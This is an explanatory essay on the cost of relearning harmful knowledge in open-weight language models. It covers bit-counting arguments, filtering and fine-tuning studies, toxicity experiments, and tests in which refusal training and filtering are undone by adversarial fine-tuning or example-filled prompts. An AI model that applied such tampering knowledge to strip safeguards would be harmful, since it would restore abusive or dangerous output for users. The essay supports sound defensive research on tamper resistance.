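# Missing information and the cost of relearning harmful knowledge

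## The claim and how missing information is counted

Large language models learn to write from vast amounts of text, and some of that text is harmful, such as abuse or technical detail that would help somebody build a weapon. Developers can delete this material before training (pretraining filtering), alter the trained model so that it no longer shows the knowledge (unlearning), or train it to refuse requests for it. But if they publish the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets, anyone can download them and continue training on a smaller dataset of their choice. This is called fine-tuning, or adversarial fine-tuning when its purpose is to restore what the developer removed.

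The amount of training needed to restore harmful knowledge varies enormously. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes safeguards that often failed within a few dozen training steps, and models trained on filtered data that resisted up to 10,000. One explanation for such gaps is that the training needed increases with the *missing information*, which is whatever someone must add to a model before it can produce some content, counted in bits relative to what the model already holds.

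The claim is that a model should relearn a hostile tone quickly and specific technical facts slowly. A model trained on ordinary human writing already has nearly everything it needs to be abusive, including the grammar, the vocabulary and the sound of people quarrelling, and lacks only a push towards using it. But fluency doesn't determine a number that the model has never seen in training.

No single paper makes the full claim. O'Brien and colleagues conjecture that filtering works against precise knowledge and fails against propensities such as toxicity, but they give no unit for measuring the difference. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) provide one in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They distinguish elicitation, which brings out an ability the model already has, from teaching, which adds one it lacked, and they measure in bits how much a model takes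 from its training data. Combining the two papers gives a stronger claim than either makes, but it needs some arithmetic before anyone can test it.

### From predictions to bits

A language model takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage of training, the developer runs the model over a huge corpus and adjusts its weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. O'Brien and colleagues used 550 billion tokens to train models with 6.9 billion weights, which is modest by commercial standards. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to much less text.

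The quantity that training pushes down is the cross-entropy loss. For a single token it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that appeared. Donoway and colleagues rely on a second reading of this number, which goes back to Claude Shannon's work on communication. Anyone who wants to write down an outcome, using a code built around a set of probabilities, needs $-\log_2 p$ bits for an outcome of probability $p$. An even chance costs 1 bit, a one-in-sixteen chance costs 4, and a certainty costs nothing. For a whole text $x$ made of tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$ the bits add up:

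$$L(x) = -\log_2 p(x) = \sum_t -\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A text's code length under a model is the number of bits needed to encode the text using the model's predictions. The better the model predicts the text, the fewer bits are needed. Papers usually report loss in nats, which are based on natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits.

Only some of those bits are missing information. Even someone who knew the subject perfectly could not predict every word choice in an article about it, so some bits always remain. The missing information is the code length under the model being measured minus the code length under a model that already had the content. Two models can assign different code lengths to an article about baking, but for someone who wants the oven temperature, only the part of the difference that comes from lacking that temperature matters.

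### Why a tone should be cheap

Suppose that a model's predictions are a weighted average over many registers, a register being a manner of writing such as academic, casual or abusive. Register $k$ has its own predictions $p_k$ and a weight $w_k$, and the weights sum to 1. The weight is roughly how likely the model finds that register before it has read anything. The probability of a text is then

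$$p_{\text{mix}}(x) = \sum_j w_j\, p_j(x) \;\ge\; w_k\, p_k(x)$$

The inequality holds because no term in the sum is negative, so throwing away all but one can only make it smaller. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides flips the sign:

$$L_{\text{mix}}(x) \le L_k(x) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w_k}$$

The left side is the number of bits the general-purpose model needs to encode the text. The first term on the right is the number a specialist in register $k$ would need. The general model therefore needs at most $\log_2(1/w_k)$ more bits than the specialist, however long the text is, because the register only has to be selected once.

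If a register, such as the speech of stage pirates, has a weight of 1/1,000, the extra information needed is $\log_2 1{,}000$, or about 10 bits. This total is the same for a short speech as for a whole novel. Over a 500-token speech, it averages 0.02 bits per token.

Bayes' rule accounts for the 10 bits. The odds are initially 999 to 1 against the pirate register. If each word of the speech is twice as probable from a pirate as from anybody else, each word doubles the odds in its favour, and they are about even after ten words. After twenty words the odds are about a thousand to one in favour, and from then on the mixture predicts about as well as the specialist.

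Because missing information is measured on a logarithmic scale, even heavy filtering adds little to the evidence needed to bring back a tone. Suppose a developer deletes 999 of every 1,000 pirate documents, and the weight on the pirate tone falls in proportion, from about one in a thousand to about one in a million. The information needed to bring the tone back then rises from 10 bits to 20, a difference that ten more words of evidence would supply.

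Real models behave enough like mixtures for the picture to be useful, though they are not literally mixtures. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, prompts containing up to 128 yes-or-no answers in the style of a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. The chance that the model answered in character stayed low at first, then climbed steeply and levelled off, which is the curve Bayes' rule produces as evidence adds up. The fitted formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with results held back from the fitting. The researchers chose personas that the model picks up within 128 examples, so the fit doesn't show that it would pick up every register as easily. The evidence also grew more slowly than the number of examples, whereas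 in a textbook mixture each example would count in full.

The extra surprisal from missing information can also be measured token by token. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) ran a larger Llama model over text written in the voice of various characters, without any information about the character in the prompt. Surprisal per token began well above its level when the prompt names the character, then decayed as the text went on. Both experiments work through the prompt, whose effect lasts only while the prompt is present. Fine-tuning would raise the weight $w_k$ itself. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) gives a harmless example of how little training may be needed. A model learned one invented word, "~kidmode", and when given that word, it explained technical subjects as if to a child.

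Donoway and colleagues reach the same sum by a different argument. A learner that already has $m$ candidate rules, all equally likely, needs $\log_2 m$ bits to settle on one, and a single well-chosen example can be enough to rule out the rest. They offer this as a toy model and warn against reading it as a description of how neural networks learn. The mixture bound needs the same caution, for two reasons. It is useless if $w_k$ is zero, as it would be for a manner of writing unlike anything in the corpus. It also treats the specialist's predictions $p_k$ as fixed, but if a developer deletes most of the pirate documents, the specialist may become worse at predicting pirate text. In that case $L_k(x)$ also rises, and the 20 bits above are an underestimate.

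### Why facts add up

The term $L_k(x)$ accounts for the facts. A recipe for an invented loaf, lantern bread, might have 40 settings, such as minutes of kneading, the position of the oven dial, and spoonfuls of an ingredient. Each setting has 16 possible values, which all look equally likely to a model that has never seen the recipe, so each takes $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits to specify. If no setting gives any hint about another, their probabilities multiply and the bits add, so the whole recipe takes 160 bits.

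Knowing the register doesn't help predict details such as the kneading time, because every register in the mixture gives the right value the same one-in-sixteen chance. Lantern bread in pirate speech therefore takes about 170 bits, with 10 for the register, counted once, and 160 for the recipe.

The same calculation applies to a whole field of knowledge. If the field contains 20,000 independent facts, each of which is one of about a thousand possibilities (10 bits), the total is 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes. The pirate voice takes as many bits as one of these facts, so the claim's whole quantitative content is that the field takes 20,000 times as many bits as the voice.

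In absolute terms, though, 25 kilobytes is only about ten pages of plain text, which is easy to store and send. If relearning a filtered field turns out to take a lot of resources, the amount of missing information alone cannot explain why.

### What a model can work out is not missing

The facts of a real field are rarely independent. Suppose that in lantern bread every resting time is twice the kneading time before it, so that 20 of the settings determine the other 20. A model that knows this rule needs only 20 values, and the missing information drops from 160 bits to 80. Text about kneading times, however harmless it looks, then also reveals the resting times. This limits what filtering can achieve, because deleting every sentence that states a fact does not remove the fact if the remaining sentences imply it.

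*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) expresses this as a formula. It splits the information that a model's weights carry about their training data into three parts: information about the general rules, information about "atomic" facts once the rules are given, and anything else the weights have memorised. The second part includes only facts that the rules do not determine, and these are the ones that are hard to relearn.

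A model can also partly know an answer. Suppose it gives the right answer to a question a probability of 0.3 and a wrong answer 0.4. Its single best guess is always wrong, so a test that marks answers only right or wrong scores it the same as a model that knows nothing. Yet the missing information is only $\log_2(1/0.3)$, or 1.7 bits. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned models on pairs of medical terms and identifier codes, and found that the strongest predictor of how fast a model acquired a pair was whether it already had this kind of partial knowledge of it.

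Code length has a weakness. It counts whatever the model fails to predict as missing information, including things the model could have worked out with a few lines of reasoning. A model may be able to multiply two six-digit numbers step by step and still give the correct product almost no probability when it has to answer at once. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by counting the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with the model's help, since such a program can prompt the model to reason before answering. The two measures should roughly agree for plain facts, such as an oven setting, but they can differ for skills.

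### The bits needed and the price paid

These counts measure how much information the model is missing. Finding that information and training it into the model each take separate effort, which the counts don't measure. They do set a minimum on what the fine-tuning data must supply. If 20,000 facts are unknown to the model and independent of everything it knows, the data must carry about 200,000 bits about them in some form, because no optimiser can recover a fact, such as a kneading time, that neither the model nor the data contains.

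Finding the same 160 bits of missing information can be trivial or infeasible, depending on the circumstances. A baker who already owns the lantern bread recipe needs no trials. A baker who has to rediscover it, and can test each setting separately, needs at most 640. If the loaf comes out right only when all 40 settings are right, and failed loaves give no hints, the baker may have to try up to $2^{160}$ combinations.

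O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the bottleneck in practice. They argue that someone equipped to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more at very little cost, whereas good text is hard to come by. They worked with WMDP, a collection of documents and test questions about proxy knowledge, meaning harmless knowledge close to a dangerous subject. They report that its makers spent over 200,000 US dollars on the datasets and evaluations. They admit that little is understood about how the effort put into a dataset relates to how well fine-tuning on it works.

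Training the missing bits into a model also takes resources, which researchers report in several units that do not convert neatly into one another.

*Examples* are the most natural unit when each one carries a separate fact, but examples repeat facts. Donoway and colleagues compare this to collecting coupons. Seeing each of $n$ equally common facts at least once takes about $n \ln n$ random draws, or a little more. For the field of 20,000 facts, that is roughly 210,000 examples, most of which repeat a fact the model has already seen.

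*Tokens* measure the volume of text, including padding. A ten-bit fact may sit in a paragraph of 200 tokens, so a token count depends as much on the prose as on the knowledge. A *step* is one update of the weights, made after the model has processed a batch of text. The longest attacks that O'Brien and colleagues ran took 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, or about 30,000 tokens per step; a different batch size would have changed the number of steps for the same text. *Compute*, the number of arithmetic operations, grows with the number of tokens and the size of the model, so training on the same dataset takes about ten times as much compute for a model ten times as large. *Money* covers all of these and the experts' time. It is the unit that an attacker cares about and the one that papers report least consistently.

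The text withheld from a model does not by itself determine how much relearning is needed, in any of these units. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models of about a billion weights with medical text filtered out. For some of these models, they also used part of the removed text during training to push medical predictions in the wrong direction, which is called suppression here. They then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until each predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. This took 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after filtering with suppression. Extra missing information, in the sense used above, explains some of that twentyfold gap, since the suppressed models also started out with worse medical predictions, but it probably does not explain all of it.

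Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that removing all information about some content from a released model, by a standard statistical measure, does not alone guarantee that fine-tuning will be slow to restore it. The fine-tuning data must still contain whatever information the model lacks, but this sets a minimum only on the information in the data. The number of training steps depends on how readily the weights move in the right direction, which a bit count does not measure.

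So bits of missing information can't be converted into training steps or dollars at a fixed rate. Donoway and colleagues found that even their own measure changes with the training procedure, and they advise keeping the procedure fixed when comparing tasks. The claim about tone and facts needs the same condition. It is easiest to test when the same model relearns both kinds of content, with the same optimiser and data of similar quality.

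## A biomedical fine-tune separated into topic, style and fact

One way to meet that condition is to fine-tune a model on a single body of text that has both a distinctive style and many new facts, then measure how much of each the model learned. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, did this with abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They wanted to know why fine-tuned models forget, and nobody had removed medical knowledge from their models beforehand, so the experiment tests learning rather than tampering. The test is early and its models are now old, but it compares style and facts directly.

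### Rewriting one thing at a time

Zhang and Wu drew 1,000 abstracts from PubMed and 1,000 texts from C4, a large collection of web pages, and used ChatGPT to rewrite them. Each rewrite was meant to change only the topic, only the style or only the facts.

One of the abstracts reports a vaccine study of 148 transplant patients. The version with a new topic describes 148 artists experimenting with grayscale painting but keeps the sentence structure and even the percentages. The casual and rap versions change the style but keep the medical content. For the factual change, ChatGPT replaced biomedical terms with random others, so the patients receive a different vaccine against a different virus. Each altered web text has a medical topic, an academic style or scrambled nouns.

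Human annotators checked 100 rewrites of each kind. The last column below shows how many more bits per token Meta's LLaMA 2 13B needed for each set of rewrites than for the original abstracts, calculated from the paper's perplexity scores.

| Rewritten abstracts | What changes | Judged good, out of 100 | Extra bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-biomedical | Topic | 97 | 0.68 |
| Counterfactual | Facts | 93 | 0.71 |
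| Casual | Style | 100 | 0.13 |
| Rap | Style | 100 | 0.52 |

These matched versions make it possible to isolate one factor. Zhang and Wu treat the probability of a text as roughly a product of three:

$$p(x) \approx p(\text{topic})\; p(\text{facts}\mid\text{topic})\; p(\text{style}\mid\text{topic})$$

This assumes that style and facts are independent once the topic is fixed. If $x_A$ is an academic abstract and $x_B$ is its casual rewrite, the first two factors are the same for both, and dividing one probability by the other removes them. Averaging over $N$ pairs gives

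$$\log \frac{p(\text{style}_A\mid\text{topic})}{p(\text{style}_B\mid\text{topic})} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log p(x_A^i)-\log p(x_B^i)\right]$$

With base-2 logarithms, the right side is the average code length of the casual versions minus that of the academic ones. Suppose a model needs 900 bits for an academic abstract and 950 for its casual version before fine-tuning, and 850 and 960 afterward. The ratio rises from 50 bits to 110, a shift of 60 bits toward the academic style. Comparing the originals with the versions on other topics, such as grayscale painters, gives the topic ratio, and comparing them with the scrambled versions gives the factual ratio.

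The factual ratio is the weakest of these measures. Zhang and Wu told ChatGPT to change only the biomedical terms, so nearly all the numbers, such as the 148 patients, appear in both versions and mostly cancel out. The ratio mainly measures whether the right terms occur together. It barely measures knowledge of specific quantities, which are the clearest examples of missing information. A model may also assign a higher probability to the original because a "brain-pancreas" graft is implausible, even if it has learned nothing about the study.

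### What the models learned first

Zhang and Wu fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, and the versions of LLaMA 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Their training sets ranged up to a million abstracts, which came to less than a billion tokens.

The topic and style ratios rose steeply, most of them by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in data. The ratio of academic prose to rap rose more than the ratio of academic prose to casual writing, as expected, since rap is further from academic style. The topic and style shifts were also largely independent, since the models came to favour biomedical topics by about the same margin in every style. The factual ratio rose more slowly.

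The early shift was concentrated in the first ten or so tokens of a text. After training on only 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts, LLaMA 2 13B had learned to expect biomedical topics and academic prose there. At 64 abstracts per update, a single pass through that much data takes about 16 to 156 updates. The learning of facts was not concentrated at the start, because facts can appear anywhere in an abstract.

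The mixture bound predicts this early shift. After the hundredth token, the topic and style shifts were much weaker but kept growing with more data, which the bound doesn't predict. This is probably because the model was also getting better at academic prose itself, as well as selecting a register it already had.

Zhang and Wu then swapped in the rewritten versions one factor at a time to measure how much each contributed to the total change in loss. Topic and style accounted for most of the improvement on PubMed and most of the deterioration on web text. Facts accounted for a small part of both.

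That result doesn't contradict the claim that facts contain far more missing information than a tone, because a factor's share of the loss change doesn't measure how much information the model had to take in. Loss counts the same saving again for every document. If a model needs 10 bits to recognise academic prose in each of 1,000 abstracts, learning to expect academic prose saves up to 10,000 bits in total, even though the model has learned only 10 bits of information. A fact saves bits only if the model has learned it, and only in the abstracts where it matters.

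The same pattern appeared when Zhang and Wu fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on up to a million court opinions, and on up to a million Amazon reviews of car products. The style shift was smaller for the reviews, which Zhang and Wu attributed to the reviews' casual and varied prose. This fits the bit count, because a model trained on the web already predicts casual writing fairly well and has less to learn about it.

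### How many parameters each kind of learning needs

In the experiment most relevant to the claim, Zhang and Wu limited how much of LLaMA 2 7B could change. They compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, with low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction, or adapter, for some of the weight matrices. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the correction is the product of a 4,096-by-$r$ matrix and an $r$-by-4,096 matrix. At rank $r = 1$, that means training 8,192 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

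Ranks 8, 2 and 1 left 0.3%, 0.07% and 0.04% of the model's parameters trainable. Zhang and Wu report that training 0.02% of the parameters was enough to learn topic and style about as well as full fine-tuning did, although the smallest share they list is 0.04%, at rank 1. With so few trainable parameters, the model learned facts much less well than it did with full fine-tuning when the training set was large.

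Rough arithmetic shows why the size of the training set would matter. For a model with 7 billion weights, an adapter of 0.04% has about 2.8 million trainable numbers. That is more than enough to store a tone, which *From Style to Facts* (2025) puts at about 5 bits. If each abstract contained just 10 bits of fact that the model lacks, ten thousand abstracts would contain 100,000 bits, which should fit easily, but a million would contain 10 million, or more than three bits for every number in the adapter. The adapter would then run short of room for facts only with the larger training sets, as it did in the experiment.

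Style can be compared with facts more cleanly than topic can. A topic pair compares a real abstract with one about an unrelated subject, so any medical knowledge the model gains also raises the topic ratio. When capacity was scarce, the topic and factual ratios on PubMed fell together. A style pair has the same facts on both sides, which largely avoids this problem.

A difference in learning rate, which sets the size of each update, complicates the result. Zhang and Wu chose the rates with the best validation scores, and the rate for the low-rank runs was about 33 times higher than for full fine-tuning of LLaMA. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because they apply to different sets of parameters. But in a separate test, raising the rate strengthened the topic and style shifts and left factual learning unchanged. The higher rate may therefore have helped the small adapters match full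 fine-tuning on style, though it wouldn't explain why they fell behind on facts.

Someone who wants only a change of tone can get more of it from the same text by raising the learning rate, but a higher rate doesn't extract more facts, and it damages the model. After training on a million abstracts at the lowest rate tested, LLaMA 2 7B scored 46.5% on MMLU, a broad exam, compared with 46.6% before training. At a rate nearly seven times higher, it scored 42.1%.

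### Simple styles and familiar ones

Zhang and Wu suggest two reasons why models learn topic and style with so little training. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and the pretraining data may already have included these topics and styles. The missing-information claim relies on the second reason, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two, because academic, casual and rap writing are all common on the web. A better test would use a style that is easy to describe but almost absent from the pretraining data, such as prose in which every sentence ends with the name of a colour. If models learned it much more slowly than academic prose, familiarity would be the main reason they learn common styles so quickly.

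The training text also repeats style more often than it repeats facts. Nearly every abstract is another example of academic prose, while a particular finding may appear in only one or two. The model may therefore learn facts slowly partly because it sees each one so seldom. An attacker using ordinary documents would face the same imbalance, but the imbalance makes the experiment less useful for comparing how much training the model needs per bit of information.

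Style and content are also hard to separate. Zhang and Wu acknowledge that terminology belongs to both. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, call the two "deeply entangled" in natural language. Before training an adapter on an author's style, they train another on plain statements of what the author's texts are about. They use this content adapter to find and suppress the parts of the model's internal activity that mostly reflect content. Without such a step, an adapter can memorise the author's subjects along with the style. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) describes a similar problem with steering vectors. Adding a single vector to a model's activations can push its writing towards a style, which supports the idea that style needs little capacity.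 But a vector built by comparing authors who write about different topics also captures some of the content.

### Higher probability and usable knowledge

For style, the probabilities a model assigns are closely related to how it behaves. A model that assigns high probability to academic prose at the start of a text will tend to write academic prose when it generates text without a prompt. The connection between probability and behaviour is looser for facts.

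Zhang and Wu compared the factual ratio with scores on six medical and biological subjects from MMLU, and found that the two followed a similar trend. The exam gains were small. LLaMA 2 7B averaged 47.1% before fine-tuning, 47.5% after 10,000 abstracts and 48.7% after a million. Its score in professional medicine rose by 2.6 percentage points, while its score in college biology did not change. Fine-tuning on a million abstracts thus made the model much more likely to sound like a medical paper but only slightly better at answering medical questions. However, the exam covers general medical knowledge, so the scores could easily fail to reflect specific findings that the model did learn.

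The factual ratio is based on swapped terms, so it may also reflect word associations rather than knowledge. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) argues that models can learn which words appear together faster than they learn the underlying fact, and that this can be enough to drive the training loss to zero. Conversely, a failed question doesn't prove that the fact is missing. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that a model can learn a fact and still fail to produce it when a request takes a different form.

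### Evidence from newer models

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) later examined 33 fine-tuned models, built on base models of 1 to 32 billion weights, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They recorded how fine-tuning had changed each model's activations on the first five tokens of unrelated web text. An AI agent that could see these changes and put five questions to each model identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, but earned a high mark for detail in only 30%. As in Zhang and Wu's results, the changes were visible at early positions and revealed the general subject most clearly. However, averaging over many texts emphasises whatever all the training documents share, so the low score for detail doesn't show that the models had failed to learn the details.

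The two papers differ on how easily other data dilutes the shift. Zhang and Wu mixed a small portion of Wikipedia into the abstracts and saw only a modest reduction in the topic and style shifts. Minder and colleagues found that adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents substantially weakened the traces. Their training sets were much narrower, with 40,000 documents about a single set of false facts, which may account for the difference. One small Llama model also learned the false facts less well when the unrelated text was added.

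*Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee et al., 2026) tested the capacity of LoRA adapters on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with an invented phone book. This is close to a pure test of missing information, since a random ten-digit number takes about 33 bits and nothing in pretraining hints at it. Higher-rank adapters stored more entries. At any fixed rank, accuracy fell once the phone book grew too large, and it fell at smaller sizes for lower ranks.

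Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026), in *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*, compared learning facts with learning a skill, rather than a style. They used a memory-saving form of LoRA to teach Qwen3-4B geographic facts about places with made-up names, then tested it on the same facts in new wording. Their target was 95% accuracy, and the model reached 79% at rank 8, 93% at rank 16 and 95% at rank 32. When they trained the model on mathematics, which it could already do fairly well, rank made almost no difference. The average score was 42.6% at rank 16 and 42.0% at rank 32.

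Neither capacity study includes a style, so neither fully repeats Zhang and Wu's comparison. Lack of capacity also can't explain one of Zheng and colleagues' results. Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, reached only 76% on the geographic facts, less than the smallest adapter. The two methods used different optimisation settings, which may have mattered more than the number of trainable weights.

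## Toxic tone in models trained on filtered text

Every style in Zhang and Wu's experiment was common on the web, so their models had seen many examples of each before fine-tuning began. Developers who filter abusive text out of a pretraining corpus want to produce a model that has seen no examples of the abusive style. If they remove all of it, the style has a weight of zero, and the mixture bound gives no reason to expect that a few bits will bring it back. If some abusive text remains, the style is only rare and takes few bits to bring back.

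### Why a tone can survive filtering

Abusive writing uses mostly the same words and grammar as ordinary writing. Words for stupidity and disgust appear in restaurant reviews, and the names of religions and nationalities fill encyclopedias. Complete examples of abuse also survive filtering, in novels with bullies, newspapers that quote hecklers, and anti-harassment leaflets that list what harassers say. A filter strict enough to remove all of this would also remove a good deal of history, journalism and fiction.

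Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safety Pretraining* that toxic content remains in pretraining datasets even after the usual filtering by web address and banned words.

As with the pirate documents, heavy filtering adds few bits. If it cuts the weight of an abusive register a hundredfold, from 1/100 to 1/10,000, the bits needed to select that register rise by $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6, to 13.3. A single insult that is 100 times more likely in abusive text than elsewhere supplies those 6.6 extra bits. For the tone to require 160 bits, as the recipe for lantern bread does, the filter would have to cut the register's weight by a factor of about $2^{153}$, a 47-digit number that exceeds the number of documents in any corpus.

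Even deleting every example might not bring the weight to zero, since a model could assemble the tone from its parts. How well models do this is an empirical question.

### How toxic the filtered models are

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained a series of OLMo-1B models, which have about a billion weights. Every model was trained on the same text from C4, the filtered web collection that Zhang and Wu also used. They added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, raising its share of the training data from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. The training sets ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained each version twice.

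They then gave the models 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets, and an automatic rater scored the toxicity of their outputs on a scale from 0 to 100. The first set, ToxiGen, contains benign prompts and toxic prompts aimed at 13 demographic groups. The second, from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), consists of unfinished texts chosen because they tend to draw toxic completions.

The model trained on C4 alone scored 41.4 on ToxiGen and 31.2 on the second set. The model with 10% 4chan text scored 49.5 and 46.1. Leaving out the forum text lowered the toxicity score by about a sixth on ToxiGen and a third on the second set, but did not come close to eliminating it.

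The clean model's scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms. A hostile prompt already gives the model some of the evidence it needs to select an abusive tone, and the rater may react to a text's subject as well as its tone. There is also no score for a model known to have seen no abuse, so nobody can tell how much of the 41.4 reflects abusive language.

In *IF-GUIDE* (2025), Coalson, Bae and colleagues found a larger effect in a smaller model. They trained Pythia-160M from scratch on a billion tokens of web text and computed a toxicity probability from 25 completions per prompt. The probability was 0.560 without filtering, 0.390 when they filtered the training text by banned words, and 0.304 when they filtered it for toxicity more generally. They suspect that models still learn from the toxic content filters leave in.

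One of their results fits the mixture picture badly. A toxic prompt should by itself supply most of the evidence for the abusive register, so filtering should matter less after toxic prompts than after harmless ones. But toxicity filtering cut the probability by about 45% after both kinds of prompt, from 0.80 to 0.43 after toxic ones and from 0.32 to 0.18 after the others. Perhaps a model this small, with so little abuse left in its training data, had become worse at writing abuse as well as less likely to start. If so, the bound underestimates the missing information.

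*RealToxicityPrompts* reported a result closer to the prediction, in models whose pretraining data included toxic text. Further training on non-toxic text made these models less toxic when they wrote without a prompt, but they could still complete prompts with toxic text.

### Compliance with harmful requests

Li and colleagues did not test how many examples of abusive text their clean model would need in fine-tuning to catch up with the other models. That would have directly measured how much training relearning takes. The closest evidence is about a different behaviour, complying with harmful requests.

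Maini and colleagues gave web documents a safety score from 0, for harmless, to 5. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections of this text, then taught all of them to refuse harmful requests, after which the models complied with almost none. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and tested them again.

The model pretrained on raw data now complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. The model pretrained only on documents that scored 0 complied with 43.8%, so strict filtering had made the model slightly more likely to comply. General ability doesn't explain the gap, because the two models averaged 42.8% and 42.7% on standard exams.

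Maths problems contain no information about how to answer a harmful request, so the models must already have had what they needed to comply, and the refusal training had only suppressed it. The missing information was close to zero in both models.

In an appendix to *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested two of these 1.7-billion-weight models, a baseline and one trained on filtered text. They fine-tuned each for about 1,200 steps on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then graded the models on 250 requests held back from training. They repeated the test after adding other safeguards to each model. The filtered variants were slightly more resistant on average, though not consistently, but they were considerably more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of compliance. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful examples, protected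 both models much better than filtering did.

A few extra bits would produce a slight increase in resistance. The success of example-filled prompts also suggests that few extra bits are needed, since a prompt can select a behaviour without changing the weights. But this is weaker evidence about tone than it looks, because complying with a request means answering the question, which every dataset of helpful conversations teaches. Filtering out hateful web pages may barely affect compliance, but it does remove examples of an abusive tone. The grader also marked whether an answer succeeded, so the scores partly reflect what the models knew. O'Brien and colleagues caution against extending the result to large models.

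### Removing a style from fine-tuning data

In a 2026 study on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Rosser and Lee looked at milder styles. Supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, they tested whether deleting the training documents responsible for a habit would stop a model from picking it up. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 documents, using a low-rank adapter, and studied seven behaviours, including bold formatting, giving both sides of an argument, a liberal lean, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

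For each behaviour, the researchers ranked the documents by estimated influence, with methods ranging from asking another model to judge each document to tracing each document's effect on the weights. They then deleted the top 10% or 25% and retrained the model. This rarely reduced the behaviour more than deleting the same number of documents at random. Only about 0.2% of the documents paired "valid" with words such as "feelings", but removing the 10% ranked most influential didn't reduce how often the model output "your feelings are valid". Stripping the bold markers from the training text didn't reduce bold formatting either.

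The methods did work when the source of a behaviour was narrow. In a control experiment, Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations, and it gave misaligned answers in 18.7% of tests. Deleting half the data at random reduced this to 13.9%. Deleting the half selected by a judge model, nearly all of it financial advice, reduced it to zero.

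Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the seven behaviours. Rosser and Lee's best guess is that fine-tuning elicits an assistant persona the model already has, and the behaviours come with it. This is plausible because OLMo 3 had seen plenty of assistant-like text in an intermediate stage of training. When Rosser and Lee started from an earlier version that hadn't been through that stage, deletion worked somewhat better. The exception was refusal, which coding problems didn't produce and targeted deletion removed, so the model probably learned it from the fine-tuning data.

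The study supports the account of toxicity only by analogy, because these habits are polite and the deletions came after pretraining. But it does show how a style can return through text that contains no examples of it.

Related work by Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers suggests why deleting examples does so little. They fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on another Gemini model's answers to 10,000 prompts, and it picked up a habit of doubting that the year was 2026. Dropping the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date had almost no effect, but replacing the answers to those prompts with another model's removed the habit. In terms of the mixture, replacing examples also adds evidence against a behaviour, while dropping them only removes evidence for it.

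### Whether a model must see abuse to avoid it

To explain their results, Li and colleagues and Maini and colleagues instead argue that a model needs some exposure to harmful text to recognise it and steer away from it. Li and colleagues tested this by applying several detoxification methods to their models. The table gives toxicity scores for the clean model and the one with 10% 4chan text in its training data, with ToxiGen first and RealToxicityPrompts second.

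| Treatment | Clean data | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 | 49.5 / 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 / 31.0 | 29.1 / 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions | 39.3 / 28.0 | 37.6 / 25.8 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 / 29.7 | 27.5 / 13.0 |
| Weak steering of activations | 36.3 / 24.8 | 16.3 / 20.1 |

The model trained on 4chan text started out more toxic than the one trained without it but was less toxic after every treatment, though ordinary fine-tuning made little difference. The gain was largest when forum text made up about 10% of the training data. Above that share, toxicity after steering rose again.

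Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. A model has more concepts to represent than it has independent directions in its activations, so some concepts must share directions. In a toy model, they found that a rare concept overlapped heavily with others and that the overlap shrank as they added examples of it. If toxicity is rare in the training data, pushing the model away from it also shifts unrelated concepts. Results from the larger models gave this some support. A simple classifier reading the activations detected toxic text about one percentage point better on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained on clean text.

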